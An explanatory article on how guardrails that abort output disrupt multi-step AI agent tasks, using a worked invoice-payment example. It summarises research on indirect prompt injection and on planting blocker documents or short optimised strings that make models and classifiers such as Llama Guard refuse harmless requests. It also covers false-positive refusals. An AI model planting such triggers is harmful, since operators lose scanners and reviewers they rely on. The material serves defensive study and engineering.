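# How guardrails that abort output affect multi-step AI agent workflows

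## How agents work and what can stop them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Given a task, the model chooses an action, calls a tool such as a web search or a command line, and reads the result. It repeats this until the task is finished, which can take hundreds of steps. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and businesses use them to answer customers or work through large numbers of documents.

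A guardrail is a check, separate from the model's answer, that can block what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what the agent is about to do. Developers add guardrails because models sometimes produce dangerous material, and because an agent with tools can do damage directly by deleting files or sending private records to the wrong person. When a guardrail blocks output in a chat, the user loses one answer, but in an agent's task it can stop the agent between two steps that belong together, such as sending a payment and recording it.

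### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs to handle a request. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the full prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which the program treats as the end of the job.

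The model retains nothing between calls. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes its interface as stateless, meaning the calling program has to send the full conversation every time. Codex also sends the full conversation, so each new prompt contains the previous one word for word, with the latest result at the end. A web page that the agent opened at step 3 is still in the input at step 40, and the choice at step 40 depends on it. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version only when it grows too long for the model.

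Suppose an online shop uses an agent to go through the day's complaints, refund orders that arrived broken and write a summary for the manager. The agent opens an email, looks up the order, issues the refund and moves to the next email. Each refund depends on text that arrived a few steps earlier, and the summary depends on all of it. The refunds also have effects outside the text the agent writes. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the changed files on the user's machine, not the closing message. Those changes remain if the agent's loop is interrupted.

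Developers lengthen the chain by splitting a job among several agents. An orchestrator agent assigns parts of the work to subagents, while in a pipeline the output of one program becomes the input of the next. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an orchestrator that has one agent query a database for departmental statistics and another email the summary. The emailing agent has no database tool, so it relies on the text it receives. If the query broke off halfway, that text may not show that anything is missing. Messages between agents carry both data and instructions, so a local failure can spread through delegation, shared context and downstream tools.

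### Where a guardrail can sit

Microsoft's Foundry platform can check an agent at four points: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview, and a developer has to turn them on. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence checks only on its input and output, so nothing it exchanges with its tools is scanned.

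Such gaps are easy to miss when several agents work together. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that in the company's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer, so an agent in the middle gets neither. The company advises developers to put a check right beside any tool that has side effects. However, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the toolkit's tool checks cover functions the developer has written but not the built-in tools for running shell commands or controlling a computer.

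By default, the same toolkit runs an input check alongside the model to save time, so the agent may already have used its tools when the check stops the run. The shop's agent could issue a refund before the check blocks the request that started the run. A developer can make the model wait for the check instead, but the agent then starts more slowly.

Output checks have a timing problem because a model produces text piece by piece and many applications pass the pieces on as they appear. Anthropic runs classifiers on this stream, so they can stop a response before the first word or partway through. Its *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, adds that output guardrails take more time and computing than input guardrails because they have to wait for the model's text and then process more of it.

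A guardrail can also check the messages between agents. Sometimes this is the only option, for instance when one agent is an outside company's service whose inner loop nobody else can inspect. MAS-Guard, built by Kachuee and colleagues, checks who may send what to whom and whether the content suits the receiving agent's role. It can let the message through, send the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, pause for a person's approval, or block the message. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, it cut the success rate of attacks by 71.5% to 86.3% compared with unguarded agents, with little loss on harmless tasks.

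### Rules, classifiers and judges

Guardrails in the same position can work quite differently. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviews guardrails against attempts to bypass models' safety training and divides these guardrails into rules, trained classifiers and language models.

A rule is a fixed test in ordinary code, such as a check against a list of forbidden phrases or permitted tools. In the database example, a rule can forbid the database agent from contacting the email service directly. Rules are fast and give the same result for the same input, but they don't account for context. A rule that forbids the word "explosive" also blocks a customer's complaint that uses the word to describe a faulty soda bottle.

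A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that scores text for some kind of harm. The guardrail blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful text but also more innocent text. Classifiers do well on the categories they learned in training and less well on dangers that are recognizable only from the whole task.

The third kind is a language model acting as a judge. It receives the user's request, the history and the proposed action, then writes an analysis that ends with a verdict of "allow" or "block". *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the dominant approach in recent research on agent safety, and notes that Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both use such judges to approve actions automatically. A judge can tell that deleting a folder is fine in one task and disastrous in another, but it adds a model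 call that the agent has to wait for before each action. Unlike a rule, which nearly always returns an answer, a judge may also run out of time or return text in which the program can't find a verdict.

### Four kinds of interruption

An agent's work may break off because of a hard stop, a model refusal, a denied tool call or a technical error. These causes call for different responses, but people often mix them up.

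A hard stop occurs when a guardrail ends the response or the whole run, regardless of what the model was about to do. For example, the shop's agent might be summarizing a complaint about a leaking battery when a classifier scores the description of the chemicals as dangerous, and the text stops mid-sentence.

A model refusal is the model's own decision to decline, expressed as ordinary text. For example, an agent might read a complaint, conclude that the customer is lying about the damage, and write that it won't issue the refund. The response is complete, so a program can't distinguish it from any other finished answer without examining the wording.

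When a check denies a tool call, it blocks that one action and the run continues. For example, if an agent proposes a $4,000 refund for a $40 kettle, the check on the refund tool rejects it and the model receives a message with the reason, so it can correct the amount. The difference between this and a hard stop may be a single setting. OpenAI's *Quickstart* explains that in the company's separate library of ready-made guardrails, a violation at a tool blocks only that call or its output by default, but a developer can choose to have it halt the run.

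Waiting and trying again often fixes a technical error, such as a payment server being down or a shop sending too many requests in a minute. Retrying works poorly after a hard stop, because the same text meets the same check. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a program will get further refusals if it continues without removing the offending turn or clearing the history.

The labels for hard stops add to the confusion. A model's response normally includes a stop reason, a field that gives the reason the output ended. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a classifier's hard stop returns the stop reason "refusal" with a success code, while OpenAI's toolkit reports its own hard stops as errors.

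### False positives and missing verdicts

A false positive is a stop triggered by legitimate work, like the one over the leaking battery. Wang and colleagues define the false positive rate as the share of harmless queries that a guardrail wrongly flags or blocks. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger its classifiers. Its billing rules give a rough idea of where false positives are most common. The company charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those categories included biology but not cybersecurity.

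A rate of false stops that looks negligible in a chat can be serious over a long task. If each check wrongly stops legitimate work with probability *p*, the checks are independent, and any stop ends the task, then a task with *n* checks finishes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand and *n* at 200, that is about 82%, so nearly one task in five would fail. Real checks aren't independent, because many of them cover the same history, and text that has passed once will probably pass again. The formula therefore overestimates failures for most tasks, but underestimates them for tasks whose history contains a passage likely to be wrongly flagged.

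Sometimes a check returns a null result, which is neither a pass nor a fail, for example because the judge model timed out or someone mistyped its name. The program around the guardrail must then either let the work proceed (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

Neither failing open nor failing closed is safe in every case. Zhou and colleagues discuss a hard cap on how much text the judge may generate. If the system fails open, an attacker can get past the judge by exhausting the cap, but if it fails closed, it shuts out legitimate users. OpenAI's documents differ by setting. In its guardrails library, a check that fails to run is reported by default as "not triggered", as if it had found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this mode "Fail-Safe", though it fails open, and offers a stricter one that raises an error. For agents doing authorized security testing, however, OpenAI tells developers to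 fail closed if the review times out or is unavailable. That seems right where a wrong action could take down somebody's network. For the shop, a day of unanswered complaints might be worse than an occasional unchecked email, though probably not worse than unchecked refunds.

### Text that only has to stop the agent

Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom write it to manipulate the agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system leaves instructions in a document, web page or email, and a model that later reads them acts on them as though they came from its user. This can work because the model receives its instructions and the untrusted data as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, David C gives the example of a job candidate who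 hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it. Database software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything that came before, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness of web agents to the same mixing of developers' instructions with other people's data. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that the agent can't just refuse to read the source, because the user's task is harmless and the agent needs the genuine data around the injection to finish it.

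Steering an agent in this way is possible but unreliable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested longer jobs involving shell commands and software installation, and found success rates from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. The tasks and attacks differ too much to compare these results directly, but in both studies the attacker had to get the model to do something it shouldn't.

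A planted trigger is text that someone places in a document, web page or tool result so that a guardrail fires when an agent reads it. The guardrail can end the response even if the model was about to ignore the text, so training a model to disregard instructions in its data doesn't remove the danger. The attacker gains less than from a successful injection, since a stopped agent won't hand over passwords or money, but stopping the agent is enough for someone who wants to keep a scanner or reviewer from finishing its work. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists deliberately setting off safety filters as a way to make an AI assistant refuse a web page. It rates that aim as medium in severity, the same as rigging a hiring decision.

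Such a trigger works only if the agent reads it and a guardrail checks text from that source. OpenAI's input guardrails check the user's opening request, so they would miss a trigger on a web page. A check on tool results would scan it, and so could a provider's classifier that covers the whole conversation.

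## Chat filters and the first planted refusals, 2022 to 2024

The first content filters for language models suited a person at a keyboard, who could reword a blocked question and try again. The error message in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for selling OpenAI's models to businesses, included the instruction "Please modify your prompt and retry." A program that works through a thousand documents overnight can't do that unless its developer planned for it. By 2023 developers were running such programs and complaining about false positives. In 2024 two research teams studied how an outsider could cause refusals on purpose.

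### What the early filters returned

The content filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, labeled text 0 (safe), 1 (sensitive) or 2 (unsafe) and erred on the side of caution, according to *How does the content filter work?*, a thread Giada started on OpenAI's developer forum. Developers decided what to do with the labeled text, though OpenAI generally advised against showing users anything labeled 2. When Cosmin reported in another thread, *Other languages and unsafe completions*, that the filter had flagged harmless Romanian text, the advice was to generate the text again, or to show it anyway if the filter was less than about 70% sure of its label.

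In August 2022 OpenAI released its Moderation endpoint, a free service that checks text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that used the endpoint to keep virtual characters appropriate for their audience. This service also returned only an assessment, so developers had to write their own code to handle flagged replies.

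According to the autumn 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service automatically ran both the prompt and the reply through classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and scored each at one of four severity levels. A blocked prompt produced error code 400. A blocked reply came back with a success code and the stop reason "content_filter", usually with no text but sometimes with part of the answer. A program that checked only the success code would therefore treat a blocked reply as complete. If the filter was down or too slow, the service let requests through unfiltered and reported the failure only in an error message in one field of the response.

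Developers soon used these models in automated jobs, where no user was present to rephrase a blocked request. A developer posting as 9 Spl (2023) described one case in *Regarding opting out of Azure OpenAI content filtering*. The developer was analyzing survey responses when an ordinary-looking text came back with the stop reason "content_filter". The developer asked to opt out because the company wrote the prompts and no end user was involved, and a Microsoft employee replied with a link to an application form. A year later, Bennis (2024) reported a similar problem in *The response was filtered due to the prompt triggering Azure OpenAI's content*. Bennis was extracting facts from focus-group discussions of a product, piece by piece, and the run failed on a few pieces that contained no violent words. These two complaints can't show how often this happened. But in both cases the text came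 from people outside the company, any of whom could have deliberately written something to trigger the filter.

### One document that blocks one answer

Many programs of this period answered questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds the documents in a collection that are closest in meaning to the question, and a language model writes an answer based on them. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) showed that a stranger who adds a single document to the collection can often keep the model from answering a chosen question. They called the document a blocker and the attack jamming.

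A business owner might use a planted refusal to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, or an employee might use one to hide customer complaints. A refusal may draw less suspicion than a planted false answer because it gives readers no claim to check, and language models refuse often enough that one more looks normal.

The attacker in this study can insert one document and keep editing it, but can't see, change or remove anyone else's. The attacker doesn't know which model or search component the system uses, but can send the system any number of questions and read the replies. The attacker also knows the exact wording of the question to block, which is realistic where a company reuses a standard questionnaire, but less so for a public chatbot.

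Shafran and colleagues tried to make the model refuse for one of three reasons: it has too little information, an answer might encourage harm, or an answer would be false or misleading. The model itself produces all three refusals, without a separate guardrail. The team made blocker documents by writing an explicit instruction to refuse, by having another language model compose the document, and by running an automated search that repeatedly altered a text and kept the versions that moved the system's reply toward a refusal.

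They tested six fairly small open models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. For each question, the model received five documents from a collection of either 2.6 million Wikipedia texts or 8.8 million web pages. The team drew 100 questions for each collection and left out those the system couldn't answer before the attack.

Blockers from the automated search stopped between 28% and 73% of the remaining questions, depending on the model, the collection and the kind of refusal. The search component retrieved a blocker for its intended question more than 97% of the time and never for a different one, so each document could disable only the question it was written for. Explicit instructions stopped 90% of questions in the best settings and less than 10% in the worst, and documents written by another model did worse in almost every setting.

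The automated search took 160 rounds on average, with 32 new variants in each, or about 5,000 questions put to the target system for each answer blocked. The resulting documents worked poorly on any model other than the one they were made for. On larger models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, they blocked at most 13% of questions. When the team ran the search directly against GPT-4o, it blocked one of ten questions. It blocked three of ten against both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but ten questions are too few to conclude much.

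The larger models also produced some false positives without any attack. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not answer a question about where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered its filter for sexually explicit material.

Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark were more vulnerable to jamming. Llama-2-7B, which the benchmark ranked as the most trustworthy of the models they compared, was the easiest to jam. They compared only three models, so the correlation is weak evidence, but it is sensible to explain it, as proposed, by the fact that a model that avoids risky answers more readily is easier to push into refusing.

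### Defenses against blockers

One defense the team tried was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Blockers from the automated search read like gibberish and had an average perplexity of 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents, so the filter separated the two well. The filter wouldn't catch a plainly worded instruction to refuse.

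Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack success rate to between 2% and 16%. In systems nobody had attacked, 5% to 14% of questions lost their answers after rewording, though a similar share gained one. In one case, the rewording translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama-2 explained Passover instead. Rewording the documents also worked, but the operator would have to reword the whole collection. Giving the model ten documents instead of five helped only somewhat. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered the success rate from 66% to 51%.

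The team also tested two ways of training a model to disregard instructions in its data, on 20 questions each. The first, StruQ, made explicit instructions less effective on two of three models, but blockers from the automated search became more effective in eight of nine settings. The second, SecAlign, kept the success rate of both kinds at 20% or less, but a model trained this way may also ignore legitimate instructions.

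### Later tests of jamming

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran all three jamming methods. On the Wikipedia collection, the methods blocked 59% to 87% of questions, but only 1% to 5% after the researchers added more texts that contained the correct answers. Including many texts with the correct answer is therefore a good defense for common topics, but it can't protect a question whose answer appears in only one place, such as a particular customer's complaint.

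In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted texts containing dangerous requests of the kind that safety training teaches models to decline. The model then refused the user's harmless question along with the planted request. With GPT-4, attackers who had no knowledge of the search component blocked 79% of the targeted questions on one collection and about 25% on two others. The attack triggered the model's own trained refusal, although Suo and colleagues describe it as triggering the model's guardrails.

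Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, retested both attacks on nine models, most of them newer. On GPT-5.2, the automated search of 2024 still blocked 20% to 25% of questions, but only 5% to 7% when a small classifier screened new documents for injected instructions. The attack by Suo and colleagues blocked only 2% to 6% on GPT-5.2, but around 70% on the older Llama-3-8B.

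A new attack by Li and colleagues did much better, blocking 69% to 95% of questions on GPT-5.2. Its documents contain no instructions. They use ordinary prose to make the question's subject look risky to discuss, which leads the model to refuse. Li and colleagues prepared the documents using a different model and never interacted with the target system. Measuring perplexity doesn't detect these documents, and none of the other defenses they tried worked consistently. Asking the model to reconsider its refusal made almost no difference, because the document had supplied a plausible reason for it. The methods of 2024 have become much less effective, but as of GPT-5.2 a single document could still make a model refuse a harmless question.

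### Setting off the guardrail itself

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first posted in October 2024, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tried to cause false positives in guardrails as well as in models. They mainly targeted Llama Guard, Meta's series of openly available classifiers that label conversations safe or unsafe. They also tested the chat models Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which generate their own refusals.

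The harmless requests came from three public datasets: Alpaca for short general questions, HumanEval for programming, and AGIEval for mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. A fourth, HarmBench, supplied harmful requests. The researchers measured each attack on harmless requests that they had set aside and not used to tune it.

They considered four attackers. Two insert a short text into the user's prompt template, the fixed wording that an application wraps around every request. The other two tamper with fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.

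| What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts a text computed from the guardrail's parameters | Access to the template and a copy of the guardrail | Llama Guard 3: 94–99% at a fixed position, 82–84% at a random one |
| Inserts a text found by trial and error | Access to the template and the ability to query the system | Llama Guard 3: 51–87%; GPT-3.5: 16–53%; GPT-4o: 12–16% |
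| Fine-tunes the model on refusals | Control of the training data | GPT-3.5: 57%; GPT-4o: 2% |
| Fine-tunes the model to refuse when a certain phrase appears | Control of the training data and the template | GPT-3.5: 78%; GPT-4o: 12.5% |

The study is best known for finding that about 30 characters of seemingly innocuous text blocked over 97% of requests on Llama Guard 3. The attacker needs the guardrail's parameters, the numbers set during training, but Meta publishes these for anyone to download. A company that builds on an open guardrail can't count on its parameters staying secret.

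The 78% figure for a ChatGPT model applies to GPT-3.5 after fine-tuning on 20 examples, and only when the attacker also places a trigger phrase in the user's prompt. A separate attack that used ten examples and no trigger phrase reached 57%. On GPT-4o, the same two attacks reached 12.5% and 2%.

Newer guardrails were easier to set off than older ones. The success rate was about 20 percentage points higher on Llama Guard 3 than on the first Llama Guard. Zhang, Xiong and Mao attribute this to developers paying little attention to deliberately caused false positives. Texts made for Llama Guard 3 also set off Llama Guard 2 on 66% of requests, but GPT-4o on fewer than 1%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o resists because it reasons before answering. This is doubtful, because GPT-4o isn't a model that works through problems step by step before replying, and the study didn't test the idea.

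The attack was weaker on long requests. It most easily blocked general questions, which were mostly under 300 characters, while logic and programming problems often exceeded 1,000. An agent's history can be hundreds of times longer than that, so the 97% figure is not a reliable estimate for agents.

The two defenses in the study did more harm than good. One makes random changes to the text before the guardrail reads it, and the other adds a protective text optimized to counter attacks. With either defense, attacks still succeeded at least 40% of the time. Even without an attack, the guardrail caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao recommend ordinary computer security and manually checking the template when many requests fail. No published study appears to have retested their attacks on newer guardrails.

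### What each attacker has to control

An attacker can jam a question just by publishing something. Review sites and forums accept text from almost anyone, and a company's own database may include whatever its customers send in. A prompt template is harder to change because it belongs to the user or the developer and sits in a settings page or a file on their machine. The attacker has to exploit a software flaw that lets outsiders write files, or trick the user into adopting a doctored template.

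Zhang, Xiong and Mao consider this attack practical. They point to 46 recorded vulnerabilities in AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models, most of which involve illicit access to files, and note that users often copy templates from articles online. Still, an attacker who can rewrite files on someone's computer can usually do worse than cause refusals, and this attack's main advantage is that it attracts less attention than a crash. The fine-tuning attacks require even more access, through an insider, a compromised training service, or a developer who downloads a poisoned dataset. A doctored template requires more access than a blocker document, but it can block nearly every request a user makes, while the document stops only one question.

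With agents, an attacker may not need access to the template, because a trigger planted in a file the agent reads could reach the guardrail. Zhang, Xiong and Mao describe this possibility in an appendix but didn't test it. The attacker would have less control over where the text lands and how much surrounds it, and both factors reduced the success rate in their experiments. By 2026, however, malware authors were planting text to make AI scanners refuse, and Zhou and colleagues had shown that text in a document can stall a guardrail without triggering a refusal.

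## What happens when a stop fires inside an agent's task, 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic built guardrail stops into the software that developers use to run agents. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit released in March, has guardrails that raise an exception, an error that ends the program unless the developer's code catches it. Anthropic followed in May with Claude 4, its first models whose responses can end with the stop reason "refusal" because a classifier cut them off. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already had their own stop signals. A program can learn from any of these signals that something stopped the model, but not what the agent had already done.

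Suppose a company's accounts department gives an agent 40 invoices. For each, it opens the invoice, finds the matching order, posts the payment and emails the supplier that the money is on its way. At the end it writes a report for the finance manager. With four tool calls per invoice and one last call for the report, the model runs 161 times. Invoice 23 comes from a firm that tests the company's network for weaknesses, and its line items describe the attacks the testers tried. A guardrail fires after the agent has paid this invoice, while it is writing the email.

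### What the calling program receives

Providers signal a stop in different ways. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists the signals for Gemini models. An answer in *FinishReason*, a 2024 thread on Google's developer forum, adds that a blocked request returns HTTP code 200, the standard code for success. *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers Bedrock, the AWS service that sells models from several companies.

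| Provider | Signal of a hard stop | What remains of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success code with the stop reason "refusal" | Any text the model produced before the stop |
| OpenAI (Agents SDK) | An exception | No final result |
| Google (Gemini) | Success code with a reason such as "SAFETY" | Nothing, because the filter clears the content |
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Error 400 for a prompt; success code with "content_filter" for a reply | Usually nothing, or the text already streamed |
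| AWS (Bedrock) | An ordinary response with the stop reason "guardrail_intervened" | A message the developer wrote in advance |

When Anthropic described its refusal signal in September 2025, a refusal came with no message for the user, and the company charged for any output the model had produced before the stop. Developers could trigger a refusal with a published test string. The response now also includes a category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. In 2025, Anthropic planned to use the same stop reason for every kind of refusal, but its current documentation still lists three forms: the stop reason, error 400 for some invalid requests, and ordinary text when the model itself refuses.

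Google has separate codes for harmful content, recitation of existing text and sensitive personal information. Developers can adjust the harmful-content filter, which is off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but they can't turn off the personal-information filter. With Gemini, the invoice that describes network attacks would probably get through, but a self-employed supplier's invoice with a home address and bank details might not.

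Bedrock gives the same stop reason, "guardrail_intervened", when a guardrail blocks an answer and when it only masks private details, for example by putting a placeholder where a supplier's email address was. A masked answer is still usable, so a program will throw away good reports if it treats every "guardrail_intervened" as a failure, and accept blocked ones if it ignores the stop reason. The developer has to turn on tracing to tell the two apart, but the trace records the private details unmasked. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* also lists "content_filtered" as a separate stop reason, so a program that checks only for "guardrail_intervened" can miss a filtered response.

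### The state of the task at invoice 23

In the example, the company uses a Claude model. On its 92nd call, the model writes in ordinary text that it has paid invoice 23 and will notify the supplier. It then begins a tool call that contains the supplier's address, a subject line and the body of the email, which repeats the line items. A classifier scores the text as dangerous, and the response ends partway through the email.

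By the time the stop fires, the company has made 23 payments and sent 22 emails. The agent hasn't opened invoices 24 to 40 or written the manager's report. The stop reverses none of the payments, because the guardrail acts on the model's text and has no connection to the bank.

If the classifier had fired one call earlier, while the model was writing the payment instruction, the agent would have made 22 payments instead of 23, but the program would have received the same stop reason. The program or a person therefore has to check the tool results in the history or the payment system to find out whether the testing firm has been paid.

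The half-written email is an unfinished tool call. When a response reaches its maximum length in the middle of a tool call, Anthropic tells developers to resend the request with a higher limit, but a higher limit doesn't help after a refusal. The company's sample agent loop runs a tool only if the stop reason is "tool_use", so it wouldn't send the email. A program that doesn't check the stop reason and just looks for tool calls in the response might try to run this one. The call would probably fail because its arguments are incomplete, but a program that tries to repair incomplete arguments could send the supplier half an email.

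How much work a stop leaves half done depends partly on where the guardrail is placed. Microsoft's Foundry platform can scan what a tool returns before the agent uses it. With that scan, the run could have stopped when the agent opened invoice 23, before paying it. The scan works only with certain tools, including Microsoft's search and SharePoint connectors.

On Bedrock, the stop might have come much later. The AWS guardrail doesn't check tool results or the arguments of tool calls, so the invoice and the email would both have passed. It does check ordinary text, including the final report. If the report quoted the testers' line items, the guardrail could block it after the agent had paid all 40 invoices.

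### Checks that fire after a tool has acted

OpenAI's input guardrails run alongside the agent by default, so a slow check on the opening request could fire after the agent had paid the first supplier. It wouldn't fire at invoice 23, because it covers only that request, and the invoices arrive later as tool results.

An output guardrail cannot prevent an action, because OpenAI runs it after the agent has finished and developers have no setting to start it earlier. If the guardrail rejects the report on the 40 invoices, the company has already made every payment and sent every email, and the manager gets an exception instead of the list.

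Only a check on a tool can intervene at invoice 23. OpenAI lets developers check a tool call before the tool runs, after it runs, or both. A check before the payment tool runs can prevent the payment, but a check afterward receives the confirmation once the money has gone. This later check can end the run with an exception, or it can replace the confirmation with a rejection message and let the run continue. If the run continues, the model gets a message that the tool's output was unacceptable instead of the confirmation, so it may well pay the supplier again.

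These checks also miss some routes to a payment. They don't cover handoffs, in which one agent passes the whole conversation to another. Developers also can't attach them directly to an agent wrapped as a tool for another agent. If a separate agent makes the payments, the developer has to put the check on that agent's payment tool.

The same timing problem can arise within a single response when the provider streams it. By default, Azure OpenAI and Bedrock hold back each piece of text until the filter has checked it. Developers who want a faster stream can have the text sent immediately and checked in the background. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter's signal then arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar mode but gives no such limit.

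In a chat window, a thousand characters is a paragraph or two, which a program can delete from the screen. A payment instruction may be under 100 characters. If a program acts on each complete instruction without waiting for the response to end, it could pay a supplier before it receives notice that the filter has flagged earlier text in the same response.

### The history that triggers the next stop

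After the refusal, the program could skip the email and tell the agent to go on with invoice 24. But each call sends the model the full history, including invoice 23, so the classifier may fire again on a request about a different supplier. This is persistent refusal, in which offending text that stays in the conversation history causes repeated stops. In an uninterrupted run, the text of invoice 23 would be in the input for 72 of the 161 calls.

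Anthropic's advice to remove or rephrase the offending turn is easy to follow in a chat, where that turn is often the user's last message. In the invoice run, the last turn is the email, so deleting it leaves the offending invoice in place, three calls back. The refusal's category, which the program didn't have in September 2025, can help narrow the search, but the response doesn't identify the passage, so the program can't easily tell which of the 23 invoices is responsible.

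Even a program that finds the right invoice can't delete only that tool result, because the history has to pair tool calls with their results. Anthropic lists a missing result among the mistakes that make a follow-up request fail with error 400. The program has to remove the call and its result together, or keep the result and change its text.

Clearing the history is easier, and Anthropic's sample code for handling refusals does this by emptying the list of messages. In a chat, the user then has to explain the question again. In the invoice run, the list may be the only record of which suppliers the agent has paid and emailed. If the program restarts the agent with its original instruction and an empty history, the agent will begin at invoice 1. It could pay 23 suppliers twice, unless the payment system rejects duplicates or the agent checks for earlier payments first.

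Repeating the request can also be expensive, because by invoice 23 each request contains the record of 91 earlier calls, and Microsoft charges for evaluating a prompt even when the filter blocks it.

Some guardrails avoid persistent refusal by checking only part of the conversation. By default, a Bedrock guardrail checks all the text in the messages sent to the model except tool results and tool calls. Developers can mark the part they want checked, such as the latest message, and for most kinds of check the guardrail then skips the rest. This prevents old text from causing new stops, but passages the developer forgets to mark also go unchecked.

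Microsoft's scan of tool responses avoids the problem differently, by keeping flagged content out of the agent's memory. The agent also stops immediately. When the scan of a proposed tool call flags something, Microsoft specifies that the agent stays stopped until a user sends new input, which may not happen until the next morning if the agent is running overnight.

Anthropic has moved toward checking more of the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares an older system, which had separate classifiers for input and output, with newer ones that evaluate each reply together with the conversation that led to it. This makes it harder for an attacker to evade the classifier by splitting a dangerous request into pieces that look harmless separately. But it also means an old tool result can affect whether an agent's new reply gets through.

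### How the failure stays hidden

The finance manager might not get an alarm when the agent stops at invoice 23, because the operator's chart shows 92 successful requests. Many companies monitor their software by counting failed requests, but a refusal from a Claude model isn't counted as one because it arrives with HTTP code 200. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates won't detect refusals.

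The agent's own loop may make the same mistake. A sample loop that Anthropic published in 2025 runs the tools if the stop reason is "tool_use" and otherwise returns whatever it has, under the comment "Final response". The current version works the same way. In the same documentation, Anthropic tells developers to always check the stop reason and gives an example that handles refusals separately. An agent built from the loop alone will treat the stop at invoice 23 as the end of the job.

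The program then saves the text of the last response as the manager's report. Here, that text is the line before the email, where the model wrote that it had paid invoice 23 and would notify the supplier. The line is accurate and reads like a routine update, but nothing in it indicates that 17 suppliers are still waiting for their money.

To detect a refusal, developers using Anthropic's own agent toolkit had to turn on streaming of partial messages and search the raw events for the stop reason. By March 2026, Anthropic had added the stop reason to the toolkit's final result. That result also has a type, such as "success" or one of several errors. The type can be "success" even when the last message's stop reason is a refusal, so a developer who checks only the type can still miss it.

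Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs the agent's loop for the customer. After a refusal, the turn ends and the session goes idle. A program that only waits for the session to go idle can't detect that 17 invoices remain, so it also has to read the stop details.

The label is most misleading in batch processing, where a customer submits many separate requests and collects the answers later. Suppose the company uses a batch to extract the supplier, date and amount from each of the 40 invoices. If a classifier stops the request for invoice 23, Anthropic still marks the result "succeeded" and gives "refusal" as the stop reason inside it. The summary shows 40 successes. If the program copies the text into a spreadsheet without checking the stop reason, row 23 may contain a supplier and a date but no amount. The total would then be too low by the amount of that invoice.

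The report's contents differ with other providers. Google's filter clears the content, so the program may save an empty file. If the program then continues the conversation, the model gets no indication that the filter blocked its last reply. Bedrock returns the developer's prepared message as though the model had written it. If that message is an apology, a person will recognize it as a refusal, but a program that forwards the agent's reply to a supplier will forward the apology.

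An exception from OpenAI's toolkit is harder to overlook, because the program crashes if the developer's code doesn't catch it. The developer can still hide the failure by catching the exception and doing nothing useful with it. In one of OpenAI's examples, the program prints that the guardrail fired and then ends. That is enough for a demonstration with a homework question, but a program paying the invoices would also need to print which payments had gone through.

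### The chance of a stop in a long task

Each call to the model is another opportunity for a false positive. Since *n* independent calls all get through with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the rate of false stops per call, the chance of at least one stop is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

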